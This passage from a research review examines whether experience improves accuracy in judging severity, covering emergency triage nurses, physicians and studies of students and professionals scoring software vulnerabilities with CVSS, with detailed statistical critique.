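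Most of these evaluations measured what doctors knew or prescribed, not how well they judged severity. Epstein and colleagues came closer when they asked 278 psychiatrists for a diagnosis from case descriptions and compared the answers with the consensus of four experts. The odds of correctly diagnosing depression were multiplied by 0.59 for each additional ten years of age or practice. If one psychiatrist had a 70 per cent chance of being right, another with ten more years would have a 58 per cent chance. This is the opposite of the small gain with experience in the mental-health meta-analyses, but an average of 0.12 can include studies in which more experienced clinicians were less accurate.

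Nearly all of this evidence compares different doctors at a single point in time, so it cannot separate the effect of growing older from that of having trained in an earlier period. Doctors who qualified before evidence-based medicine became common may follow guidelines less closely throughout their careers, and later generations may not show the same decline. Choudhry and colleagues also note that nobody had rigorously tested whether older doctors judge complex cases better.

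Some studies may find that accuracy improves with experience and others that it declines because accuracy rises early in a career and later levels off or falls. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) summarises a study in which emergency physicians with more than a year and a half of experience made fewer errors, while age made no difference. Choudhry and colleagues' review includes two studies that found a peak. In one of them, Rhee assessed 454 physicians, and those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care. A straight line fitted to this kind of pattern would show a small gain, a small loss or no change, depending on which years of practice the study covered.

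### Triage by years of experience

Triage nurses sort patients as they arrive at an emergency department. Over 70 per cent of US departments used version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention is at level 1, and one who cannot safely wait is at level 2. For the others, the nurse estimates how many resources the patient will need, such as X-rays, blood tests or a specialist's opinion. A patient expected to need two or more resources is at level 3, or level 2 if the vital signs are worrying. One resource means level 4 and none means level 5. The index measures danger to the patient at the top of the scale and expected workload lower down.

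Researchers can check a triage level against the answer in the index's handbook, an expert's review of the patient's record, or what happened to the patient next. The usual outcomes for this last check are death within a short time and admission to intensive care (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*). *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* found that almost a third of the levels in a large set of US records were wrong, and that the index identified only 65.9 per cent of critically ill patients. A correct rating may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, as with software flaws that are repaired quickly. Studies of nurses' traits mostly use handbook answers or expert reviews.

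Studies conflict on whether work experience is related to triage accuracy. *A review of triage accuracy and future direction* (Tam, Chung and Lou, 2018) describes nine studies, at least four of which examined the question. Chen and colleagues found that experience mattered, while Martin and colleagues, Mistry and colleagues, and *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015) found no relation.

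Two more recent studies linked experience to greater accuracy. Seo, Lee and Jang (2024), in *Factors influencing the classification accuracy of triage nurses in emergency department*, examined the records of a hospital in Seoul, and Suamchaiyaphum (2026), in *Exploring the Relationship among Nurse-Specific Factors and Triage Accuracy*, surveyed emergency nurses. But a conference abstract, *Effects of Experience Level of the Nurse on Triage Accuracy*, reported that less experienced nurses were slightly more accurate.

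| Study | What the nurses rated | Correct levels | Relation to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Taiwan | 10 written cases, 279 nurses | 56.2% | More accurate with experience |
| Martin and colleagues, US | 1,644 real patients, 64 nurses | 58.7% | None |
| Jordi and colleagues, Switzerland | 30 written cases, 69 nurses | 59.6% | None |
| Mistry and colleagues, three countries | 25 written cases, 87 nurses | 59.2% | None |
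| Seo and colleagues, South Korea | 787 real patients | 84.9% | More accurate with triage experience |
| Suamchaiyaphum | 3 written cases, 132 nurses | 62.6% | 9 to 20% more accurate with years in emergency nursing |
| *Effects of Experience Level* | 200 patient records | 83% (average 1.8 years), 75% (average 10.9 years) | None |

Some studies measured experience as years in nursing or in an emergency department, while others measured time spent on triage. Jordi and colleagues measured both. Nurses with more than five years in emergency care rated 59.3 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 60.5 per cent for those with five years or less. If we treat the answers as independent, we can rule out an advantage of more than about 4 percentage points for the longer-serving group.

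Time spent using the index seemed a better predictor of accuracy, which rose from 58.1 per cent among nurses in their first year with it to 67.2 per cent among those with more than three years. But the differences were not significant, and the top group had only six nurses. All six worked at the same hospital, the only one of the four that had used the index for that long, so something else about that hospital could explain their scores.

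The Seoul study had the advantage of using real patients, and nurses who took longer over a patient were also more accurate. But a senior nurse and an emergency physician judged each triage level against the later diagnosis and treatment, which the triage nurse did not have. Any reviewer who can see the original level may also be inclined to agree with it. Accuracy tended to be higher in expert reviews of real records than in written cases, although Martin and colleagues' study is an exception.

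The largest sample of nurses in this group of studies provides little evidence that experience predicts accuracy. For *Emergency department triage* (2006), 423 nurses from 48 Swedish departments each rated 18 written cases. The related thesis, *Registered nurse-led emergency department triage*, concludes that statistical methods could explain only a limited part of the variation in accuracy, and that clinical experience may have some effect.

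Experience may improve consistency more than accuracy. The Brazilian study *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* found that nurses' professional experience was associated with the reliability of their ratings, both between nurses and for the same nurse on two occasions. In earlier research on the same triage system, experienced nurses agreed somewhat more with the reference rating, but the difference was not significant.

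In the Swiss study, accuracy depended far more on the case than on the nurse's experience or diploma. All 69 nurses gave the correct level for one case, but only one nurse did for another, a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and fever. Accuracy differed by no more than about nine points between nurses grouped by experience or diploma. Although the nurses got four cases in ten wrong, they agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) and shared many of their mistakes. Even so, 78 per cent felt confident or very confident about their answers. Tam and colleagues suggest that instructors may have passed on their own misunderstandings of the index.

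### Knowledge and training

Studies link triage accuracy to tested knowledge more consistently than to years of experience. The review *Do knowledge and experience have specific roles in triage decision-making?* found numerous studies in which factual knowledge improved triage decisions and none in which experience had a significant independent effect. Chen and colleagues later reported a positive result for experience, so the review's finding on experience is out of date, but no study in the table shows experience helping as much as training appears to.

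Suamchaiyaphum's survey gives the clearest comparison: nurses who had completed refresher training in triage had 3.07 times the odds of a correct rating compared with those who had not. If an untrained nurse had a 50 per cent chance of being right, a trained one would have a 75 per cent chance. A bachelor's degree roughly doubled the odds compared with the shorter associate degree, and a trauma nursing course multiplied them by 2.20. Nurses were not randomly assigned to training, and conscientious nurses may be more likely both to attend courses and to rate patients correctly. Each nurse rated only three written cases, so the individual scores are also very rough.

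In the Swiss study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four hospitals, although only two held regular refresher training. The training can seem to work if only level 1 cases, the most urgent, are considered. Nurses at the two hospitals with regular sessions recognised 53 per cent of these, compared with 23 per cent at the other two. But they got only 54 per cent of level 5 cases, the least urgent, right, compared with 81 per cent at the others. They seem to have rated patients as more urgent in general, which raised their accuracy at level 1 and lowered it at level 5. They also worked at the two large city hospitals, where they may see more seriously ill patients.

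A before-and-after comparison comes closer to testing whether training causes the improvement. Tam and colleagues describe a programme in which Brosinski and colleagues gave 15 nurses four training sessions of about 20 minutes over a month. The department's triage accuracy was significantly higher in the three months after the programme than in the three months before. Other changes in the department could have contributed, and 15 nurses is a very small sample. But every nurse in the department took part, so the result is hard to attribute to better nurses choosing to attend.

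Nurses' opinion of their own skill is no substitute for a test, because it can be much more favourable than their scores. *Triage knowledge and skills among nurses in emergency units of Specialized Hospital* reports that 51.5 per cent of nurses in Hawassa, Ethiopia, had low scores for triage knowledge, while 76.2 per cent considered their triage skill good.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They agreed on two conditions for experience to produce skilled intuition. The situation has to offer cues reliably related to the right answer, and the person needs enough opportunity to learn them. Prompt, clear feedback provides that opportunity by letting people discover and correct their mistakes.

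Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Someone can be excellent at one part of a job and poor at another after the same number of years.

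Their best medical example is a group of neonatal intensive care nurses who could recognise infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Interviews about particular incidents revealed a range of cues, some of which were absent from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Both conditions held, because the infections produced early signs and the nurses soon learned from the tests whether their suspicions were right. Researchers later turned the cues into a course for new nurses.

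Mental-health prognosis meets neither condition well. The outcome may take months or years, it depends on events nobody could foresee at the first meeting, and the clinician may never hear about it. Christie similarly writes in *Expertise in nurses' clinical judgments* that feedback on many nursing judgements is delayed or never comes.

Physicians see the outcomes of the treatments they choose, but they can learn very little from individual cases about which treatment is better. If a new drug reduces deaths from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, a doctor who treats 50 such patients a year would see on average one fewer death a year, which is too small a difference to notice against ordinary yearly variation. Detecting it takes a trial with thousands of patients, so doctors learn that the drug is better by reading about it rather than from their own practice.

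Assessors can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patients' tongues without washing hands in between, which infected the patients and made the predictions come true.

Triage is only partly suited to learning from experience. Vital signs and symptoms are fairly good cues to severity, and a physician examines the patient soon afterwards, but by then the nurse is dealing with the next arrivals and may not learn the result. Nurses are also likely to hear more about patients whose urgency they underrated, such as one who collapses in the waiting room, than about patients who were seen sooner than necessary. Years of triage may therefore not improve accuracy much, and a training session that supplies the correct answers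 can provide the missing feedback.

Checking identity documents is an extreme case of practice without correction, because a notary who accepts an impostor's driving licence will usually never find out. Megan Papesh asked more than 800 notaries, who averaged over eight years of experience, to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When experience does not lead to expertise*, they were right 76 per cent of the time, the same as bank tellers, while students scored 79 per cent. Accuracy did not improve with years in the job, which ranged from 2 to 48, or with the number of checks a notary made each week. The article attributes this to a lack of training, not specifically to a lack of feedback. The only professionals known to outperform novices at matching unfamiliar faces are forensic image examiners, who receive long and rigorous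 training in facial analysis.

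## Students and security professionals scoring the same vulnerabilities

Nurses who have taken triage courses have usually practised triage too, so it is hard to separate what they learned in class from what they learned at work. This is easier in software security, where some people study the subject at university and others learn it on the job. Allodi and colleagues had both groups score the same vulnerabilities with version 3 of CVSS, along with computer science students who had neither background. They reported the experiment in a 2018 preprint, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, and in a journal article two years later.

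### The groups and the task

The experiment had 73 participants. Thirty-five were master's students in computer science at the University of Trento who had taken no security courses. Nineteen were master's students in information security at the University of Milan who had three to four years of security training. The other 19 were professionals with a median of six years in security. They included analysts, IT auditors and penetration testers (who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses). None of the professionals had specialised in security at university.

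All three groups attended the same introductory seminar, which one of the researchers taught. Participants then had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws, drawn at random from the 100 that the CVSS Special Interest Group had used to define the standard. That left three minutes per flaw; members of the Special Interest Group usually take two to five. Participants worked from the short public description of each flaw, a summary of the metrics and a scoring guide. None of them had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before.

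The researchers counted an answer as an error if it differed from the Special Interest Group's. They discarded incomplete and invalid assessments, which left 1,924 of 2,190. They kept 82 per cent of the computer science students' assessments, compared with 94 per cent of the security students' and 92 per cent of the professionals'. Seven of the computer science students ran out of time. If they also skipped the flaws they found hardest, the results overstate this group's accuracy.

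Answers from the same person are related, and so are answers about the same flaw. The researchers allowed for this by fitting a mixed-effects logistic regression to each metric:

log(odds of an error) = constant + group + confidence + type of flaw + assessor's intercept + flaw's intercept

The type of flaw is a broad category, such as cryptographic problems or missing input checks. The two intercepts account for differences in how often people in the same group err and in how hard flaws of the same type are. A group's odds ratio is its odds of an error divided by the odds for computer science students on the same flaw.

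### Errors by metric

| Metric | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.70 (0.47 to 1.04) | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.87) |
| Attack complexity | 0.58 (0.38 to 0.87) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.89) |
| User interaction | 1.05 (0.72 to 1.53) | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.53) |
| Privileges required | 0.75 (0.55 to 1.04) | 0.72 (0.52 to 0.99) |
| Confidentiality | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.64) | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.61) |
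| Integrity | 0.46 (0.32 to 0.67) | 0.47 (0.32 to 0.68) |
| Availability | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.52) | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.49) |

*Odds ratios for an error, relative to computer science students, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.*

The professionals had significantly lower odds of an error than the computer science students on every metric. The security students had significantly lower odds than the computer science students only on attack complexity and the three impact metrics. Their estimated odds were also lower on attack vector and privileges required, but the intervals for those odds ratios just include 1. They had no advantage on user interaction.

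Security students had their largest advantage over computer science students on the impact metrics, and professionals had about the same advantage on those metrics. Computer science students know what confidentiality, integrity and availability mean, but Allodi and colleagues suggest that security courses teach people to apply these ideas formally. They expected courses on access control to help as much with the privileges metric, but the benefit was marginal.

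The professionals and the security students had nearly the same odds ratios on every metric except user interaction, where the professionals' odds of an error were about a third of the students' (0.36 / 1.05 = 0.34). In the preprint's direct comparison of the two groups, only that difference was significant. The comparison treats all answers as independent, which normally produces too many significant differences, so a large difference on another metric would probably have been significant too. With 19 people in each group, a moderate one might not have been. On availability, for example, the professionals' odds of an error were 0.94 times the security students', with a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4 calculated from the published intervals.

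The groups also differed in ways that the regression could not adjust for. The computer science and security students came from different universities, so some of the gap between them could reflect the university rather than the subject. The professionals had signed up for a training course on CVSS, so they may have been unusually keen to learn it.

Error rates on individual metrics were high, mostly between 30 and 60 per cent, but the final severity scores were only slightly off. Most wrong answers were one step away from the right one. Participants tended to overstate the privileges an attacker needs, which lowers the score, and to understate the complexity of the attack, which raises it. These mistakes partly cancelled out, as they did for the fax flaw.

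### From odds ratios to error rates

The preprint also gives the average size of each group's errors. For a metric with only two possible answers, this equals the share of wrong answers. On user interaction, both groups of students were wrong 45 per cent of the time and the professionals 28 per cent. On attack complexity, the computer science students were wrong 47 per cent of the time and the other two groups 35 per cent.

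We can compare these figures with the odds ratios. An error rate of 45 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. Multiplying by the professionals' ratio of 0.36 gives 0.29, which converts back to an error rate of 23 per cent. The observed rate was 28 per cent. Most of the discrepancy arises because the regression's ratio applies to a single flaw, while the error rates average over 30 flaws. Almost everyone gets some flaws right and others wrong, whatever their background, and this brings the group averages closer together. A common approximation corrects for it:

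log(ratio between group averages) ≈ log(ratio from the regression) / √(1 + 0.35 × V)

V, the combined variance of the assessor and flaw intercepts, is 1.61 for user interaction. The corrected ratio is 0.44, and the predicted error rate is 26 per cent.

Professionals made 38 per cent fewer errors than security students on user interaction (an error rate of 28 per cent, compared with 45). Allodi and colleagues write that the professionals were "approximately 60% less likely to err", which treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. They make the same mistake when they state that security knowledge made people 30 to 60 per cent less likely to err. On attack complexity, the reduction was about a quarter.

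Accuracy often depended more on the flaw than on the assessor. For user interaction, the odds of an error were 3.3 times as high for a flaw one standard deviation harder than average, but only 1.5 times as high for an assessor one standard deviation worse than others in the same group. Flaws varied more than assessors on five of the seven metrics, all except attack complexity and privileges required. Group, confidence and type of flaw together explained only 4 to 13 per cent of the variance. In the Swiss triage study, accuracy also depended more on the case than on the nurse.

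### Three flaws that separated the groups

The researchers describe three flaws in detail, and these suggest what the professionals knew about user interaction that the students did not.

Microsoft's Office Web Components had a flaw that let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through a malicious web page. All three groups understood that the attack could be carried out remotely, but only the professionals consistently recognised that the victim had to open the page first. Allodi and colleagues think the professionals found this easier because their organisations regularly receive phishing messages that work the same way. Both groups of students rated the attack as complex, and they seem to have done so because they mistook the description's long list of affected software versions for special conditions that an attacker would need.

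A flaw in Java let "remote attackers" gain privileges through a specially made image file. Many students therefore answered "network" for the attack vector. The correct answer was "local", because the vulnerable program opens the file on the victim's machine. The professionals mostly avoided this error. But all three groups often underrated the impact, probably because gaining privileges sounds like a moderate loss. The attacker would actually gain full access, because Java usually runs with high privileges.

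Security courses helped students score a flaw in Sophos disk-encryption software, which failed to ask for a password when a computer woke from sleep. Nearly all the security students and professionals recognized that an attacker needed no privileges, but fewer computer science students did, perhaps because the description mentions authentication. All three groups did well on the attack vector and the impact metrics, for which the description was clear.

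These explanations are the researchers' interpretations of the error patterns, but they fit the regression results. The students seem to have learned from courses what an attacker gains and needs, while the professionals seem to have learned at work how attacks involve ordinary users.

### Confidence

Participants stated for each flaw whether they were confident in their assessment.

| Group | Confident | Not confident | Left blank |
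|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science students | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Security students | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Professionals | 48% | 32% | 20% |

The computer science students differed significantly from the security students and the professionals, but those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. So at the group level, confidence matched accuracy fairly well.

Within groups, confidence predicted accuracy only for impact. Confident assessments had 0.64 times the odds of an error on integrity and 0.71 times on confidentiality. If an assessor without confidence was wrong about integrity half the time, a confident one would be wrong 39 per cent of the time. For attack complexity and privileges required, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.01, so confidence did not predict accuracy. One reason may be that participants stated their confidence only once for all seven answers, so a person who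 was sure about the damage but unsure about the privileges could not say so.

### Experience and knowledge among the professionals

The researchers next looked for traits that separated accurate professionals from less accurate ones. Thirteen of the 19 professionals had completed a background questionnaire, and they contributed 357 valid assessments. Their experience ranged from two to 15 years. After dropping traits that overlapped too much, the researchers kept years of experience, self-rated knowledge of attack techniques, and self-rated knowledge of system security.

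| Metric | Each year of experience | Knowledge of attacks | Knowledge of system security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.96 | 0.49* | 1.14 |
| Attack complexity | 0.95 | 0.42* | 0.74 |
| User interaction | 0.86* | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | 0.80* | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Confidentiality | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Integrity | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Availability | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

*Odds ratios for an error among the 13 professionals. For the two kinds of knowledge, the comparison is with people who called themselves novices. An asterisk means that the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.*

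Each additional year of experience was associated with lower odds of an error on user interaction and privileges required. Starting from the professionals' average error rate of 28 per cent on user interaction, one more year corresponds to a rate of about 25 per cent and five more years to about 15 per cent. Knowledge of attacks was associated with lower odds of an error on attack vector and attack complexity. About half of the professionals called themselves novices at attack techniques. Given an average error rate of 35 per cent on attack complexity, an odds ratio of 0.42 implies that the novices were wrong about 45 per cent of the time and the others about 26 per cent.

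Knowledge of system security had no significant effect on any metric, but we cannot conclude that it made no difference. Its estimates for the three impact metrics lie between 0.42 and 0.48, about the same as the estimate for the effect of attack knowledge on complexity. They are not significant because their intervals are wider. The interval for availability, for example, runs from 0.15 to 1.07.

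The asterisks are a poor guide to the effect of experience for the same reason. The ratio for experience was 0.86 on confidentiality, integrity and user interaction, but only the user interaction estimate was precise enough to be significant. All seven ratios for experience are below 1, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit of experience on every metric.

### How fragile these results are

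The table contains 21 coefficients, and about one would be significant by chance even if no trait had any effect. The probability of getting four or more significant coefficients by chance would be about 2 per cent if the tests were independent, but they are not, because the same 13 people gave all the answers.

Regressions of this kind also produce too many false positives when the answers come from only a few people. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports simulations of mixed-effects models without a small-sample correction. With six clusters of related observations, the false-positive rate was about 8.5 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent, and with 70 clusters it was still about 5.5 per cent. Each professional here is a cluster, so the false-positive rate here may lie between those two figures. If it were 8 per cent, the probability of four or more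 false positives would rise from 2 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0024. The published confidence intervals imply p-values between about 0.02 and 0.05 for the four significant results, so none would pass. The sample of 13 people is also too small for precise estimates. In the regression for privileges required, for example, the constant has a confidence interval from 1.8 to more than 3,000.

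Practice at scoring, one of the traits the researchers dropped, could also explain part of the apparent benefit of attack knowledge. According to the preprint, professionals who knew about attacks tended to have scored vulnerabilities before, with earlier versions of CVSS or other methods. The professionals also rated their own knowledge, so a modest expert and an overconfident beginner might have chosen the same level.

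The result for years of experience does not have this last problem, but it still needs confirmation from a larger group. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and got a conflicting result on years of experience.

### Did the combination of skills matter?

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* makes a stronger claim in its abstract, that a person's combination of skills influences the quality of an assessment more than specialisation or years of experience. The journal article omits this claim from its abstract, though its discussion still says that the combination of skills "explains most of the subjects' variance".

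The regression does not test whether combinations of traits matter. It adds up the effects of the three traits on the log odds, so knowledge of attacks multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor whether or not the person also knows system security. Showing that a combination matters would require an extra term for people who have both kinds of knowledge, or a comparison between people with the same number of skills but different ones. Thirteen professionals are too few for either, since splitting them by two kinds of knowledge would leave about three people in each of four groups.

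Years of experience and knowledge of attacks each had a significant effect on two metrics. Five years of experience multiply the odds of an error on the user interaction metric by 0.86⁵, or 0.47, which is about as large as the effect of attack knowledge on the attack vector metric. The results therefore do not show that skills matter more than years of experience.

The figures for explained variance support the claim less than they seem to. The fixed part of the regression explained 7 per cent of the variance for attack vector, 22 per cent for attack complexity, and 10 to 16 per cent for the other metrics. But it includes the type of flaw as well as the traits, so the traits alone must explain less. For six of the seven metrics, the assessor and flaw intercepts accounted for more variance than the fixed part did. The claim fits user interaction and attack vector best, because almost no variation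 between the professionals remained on those metrics once the traits were in the model. Considerable variation remained for integrity and privileges required. The article does not report how much the 13 professionals varied before the traits were added, so we cannot tell how much of that variation the traits accounted for.

The results give some support to a narrower idea, that different skills help with different metrics. Suppose two professionals know system security equally well, but one has ten years of experience and is a novice at attack techniques, while the other has four years and knows them well. By the estimates in the table, the more experienced person would have 1.75 times the other's odds of an error on attack complexity (0.95⁶ / 0.42) but only 0.31 times the odds on user interaction (0.86⁶ / 1.32). An employer who asked for a minimum number of years would favour the more experienced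 person for both tasks. The clearest sign that the metrics differ is the contrast between the estimates for attack knowledge on complexity (0.42) and on user interaction (1.32), although we picked it out after seeing the results.

Other studies had similar findings. Allodi and colleagues describe an experiment by Acar and colleagues in which developers wrote programs using cryptographic libraries. Security background did not predict whether the programs worked, but developers with security skills wrote more secure ones. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small study of developers working with AI coding assistants, only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. The two differed in seniority. Their particular security knowledge and habit of asking the assistant about security seemed to distinguish them from the other participants, but two people are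 too few to establish a pattern.

A person with several skills may be more accurate than the separate effects of those skills would predict, but this remains a conjecture. The preprint's abstract includes knowledge of the affected software in its combination of skills, but the value of that knowledge is also a conjecture, because the questionnaire asked about system security in general and not about the products in the test.

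### Why trained students came close to professionals

Allodi and colleagues' main explanation is that the task was new to everyone. Experts rely on rules learned from familiar problems and lose much of their advantage when those rules do not apply. The article cites an experiment described in *When physical intuition fails* (Singh, 2016). Singh asked 20 physics professors how the final speed of a spinning wheel depends on friction if the wheel drops onto a floor, slips for a while and then rolls.

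Friction does not affect the wheel's final speed, because more friction speeds the wheel up faster but for a proportionally shorter time. Seventeen of the professors concentrated on only one of these two effects, and none had an intuition that led to the right answer. Of 67 students who had just taken an exam on the topic, seven gave the correct answer, but only one had sound reasons. Five of the professors also answered an equivalent but familiar question, about a bullet stopping inside a block of wood, and all five got it right.

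The comparison with CVSS is only partly convincing. The professors still approached the wheel problem much more systematically than the students, and Singh expected them to solve it if they had more time. About half of the professionals who completed the questionnaire had measured vulnerabilities before, so the task was not entirely new to them. The professionals did best on user interaction, which was a separate question only in the new version of CVSS. Their familiarity with attacks apparently still helped them when the scoring method was new.

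Experienced people may sometimes ignore new instructions and fall back on what they already know. Allodi and colleagues connect this with the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners does little for experts or even hinders them. If the professionals had ignored the new instructions, they would be expected to follow the older convention and answer "network" for flaws like the one in Java, but they made that error less often than the students did. The researchers did not report whether professionals who had used earlier versions made it more often.

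The preprint also suggests that students and professionals perform alike on tasks that call for subjective interpretation, and that professionals do better when only technical skill or practice matters. Two earlier experiments fit this pattern. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) reports that when Höst and colleagues asked project managers and graduate students to judge which factors affect the duration of software projects, the two groups' judgements differed little. Salman and colleagues compared students and professionals applying a new way of writing software, and neither group was better overall. According to the preprint, the professionals in that research did better when they could work in their usual way.

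Romano and colleagues' own experiment fits this pattern less well. In it, 62 undergraduates and 42 professionals fixed bugs in the same program, a technical task that professionals do every day. The students fixed 55 per cent of their bugs and the professionals 28 per cent. But the conditions favoured the students, who had 40 minutes for four bugs and had already practised in earlier sessions. The professionals had 45 minutes for six bugs, and the researchers interrupted them three times with messages from a simulated customer or manager. At one of the three offices, the professionals did about as well as the students. That office had the least experienced staff, with an average of 2.5 years in the job, and the highest share of people with a master's degree.

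*SECURE* (2024), a set of cybersecurity questions for testing language models, includes a smaller comparison. Seven doctoral students answered 77.3 per cent of a sample of the questions correctly, compared with 72.2 per cent for seven professionals with two to ten years of experience. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but the results don't suggest that professionals are much more accurate.

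The professionals may also have had too little information to use what they knew. At work they could have looked up technical reports, tested the software or asked a colleague. In the experiment they had a few lines of text and three minutes, so the results may understate how accurate professionals are in practice.

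## Years, self-rated expertise and tested knowledge among 196 vulnerability scorers

Allodi and colleagues studied thirteen professionals, too few to settle whether years of experience make an assessor more accurate. In the winter of 2020 to 2021, Wunder and colleagues looked for an effect in 196 people who used CVSS in their current work and had done so for about six years on average. They also tested the participants on the official CVSS rules, so they could compare self-rated expertise with actual knowledge.

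### Four flaws and five scored answers

The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, Reddit and two technology news sites, and split them at random into two groups. Each group scored four flaws with version 3.1. Several experienced users had said they felt drained after an earlier trial with ten flaws.

The researchers measured accuracy using five answers per person. For three of the flaws in each set, they marked only attack vector, user interaction and scope, and only where experts had told them that assessors often disagree. They didn't mark answers about the remaining item, a "security deficiency" such as a web server that reveals which software version it runs. This helps an attacker but does no damage by itself. The reference answers came from FIRST's document of worked examples, which covers the same flaws or similar ones.

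| Flaw | Metric | Reference answer | Participants who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script delivered by a link | User interaction | Required | 75% |
| | Scope | Changed | 39% |
| Malicious script stored on a website | User interaction | Required | 59% |
| | Scope | Changed | 39% |
| Database commands sent by a logged-in attacker | Scope | Unchanged | 65% |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Attack vector | Local | 60% |
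| | Scope | Unchanged | 61% |
| Google Chrome, malicious image in a PDF | Attack vector | Network | 71% |
| | Scope | Unchanged | 63% |
| Banking app that accepts a fake server | Attack vector | Network | 67% |

*Percentages calculated from the counts in *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, which the researchers published with their data. The first three flaws went to one group and the last three to the other.*

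The first group gave 2.8 of the five reference answers on average and the second group 3.2.

Some of the disagreement arose because the official examples count visiting a web page as user interaction. A script stored on a website runs for everyone who visits the page, without the attacker having to trick anyone into clicking a link, so many participants answered that the attack needs no user interaction. The Acrobat and Chrome flaws look similar because both involve a malicious PDF, but they have different attack vectors. Acrobat is a separate program that opens the file after it has arrived, which makes the attack local, while Chrome handles the file as part of browsing, which makes it a network attack. Participants noticed a difference, with 71 per cent answering "network" for Chrome and 39 per cent for Acrobat.

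Participants' answers on scope barely depended on the flaw. For each of the five flaws, between 61 and 65 per cent answered "unchanged", whether or not that was correct. Across all the scope questions, they gave the reference answer 53 per cent of the time, when random guessing would give 50. One participant remarked that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Professional scoring organisations also disagree about scope. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 01/23/2026* (2026) lists a flaw whose scope VulDB, a vulnerability database, rated as unchanged and NIST analysts rated as changed. The choice can affect the severity rating, since changing only the scope of the Chrome flaw raises its score from 8.8 (high) to 9.6 (critical).

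### What the test asked

Participants also answered seven multiple-choice questions about how they usually apply CVSS. The official documents give a correct answer to each.

| Situation | Answer in the documents | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the impact of an attack | Assume the reasonable worst case | 33% |
| The attack needs advanced knowledge | Assume the attacker has it | 70% |
| The attack needs a particular configuration | Assume the system has it | 47% |
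| The attack relies on deceiving people | Adjust the user interaction metric | 81% |
| Moderate damage is possible without special rights, serious damage with an administrator's | Answer "high" for privileges required | 15% |
| The damage spreads beyond the flawed component | Rate whichever component suffers most | 40% |
| Meaning of "availability" | The working of the component, not access to its data | 38% |

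The average participant answered 3.2 of the seven questions correctly, while random guessing among the substantive options would have got about 2.8 right. Yet half of the participants rated their own expertise in version 3.1 as advanced or expert.

The scorers claimed less knowledge of the documents. Just over half described their knowledge of the specification as basic or non-existent, and 29 per cent had never consulted it.

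### What predicted accuracy

Wunder and colleagues converted each person's number of correct answers into standard deviations from the group average, because one group had slightly harder vulnerabilities to score. One standard deviation is about 1.2 correct answers out of five. They then fitted a linear regression with eleven predictors.

| Predictor | Coefficient | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
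| Each year of working with CVSS | 0.013 | −0.02 to 0.05 |
| Self-rated knowledge of the documents | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Self-rated CVSS expertise: intermediate, compared with low | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Self-rated CVSS expertise: advanced or expert, compared with low | 0.35 | −0.10 to 0.80 |
| Using the official documents when scoring | 0.42* | 0.08 to 0.77 |
| Correct answers to the seven test questions | 1.16* | 0.41 to 1.91 |
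| Not having taken FIRST's course | −0.26 | −0.87 to 0.35 |

*Intervals calculated from the published t-statistics. An asterisk marks a significant result.*

The test's coefficient of 1.16 makes sense as the difference in accuracy between getting none of the seven questions right and getting all of them right. It cannot apply to each question, because seven questions would then make a difference of eight standard deviations, and the accuracy scores cover a range of less than four. Each additional correct answer therefore goes with 0.17 standard deviations higher accuracy, or about a fifth of one marked answer. Using the documents goes with about half a marked answer.

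Ten more years of experience with CVSS is associated with an increase in accuracy of 0.13 standard deviations, or about a sixth of an answer. The interval for this estimate runs from −0.24 to 0.50, and the upper end equals the estimated benefit of three more correct test answers. The survey therefore rules out a large effect of years, but not a moderate one.

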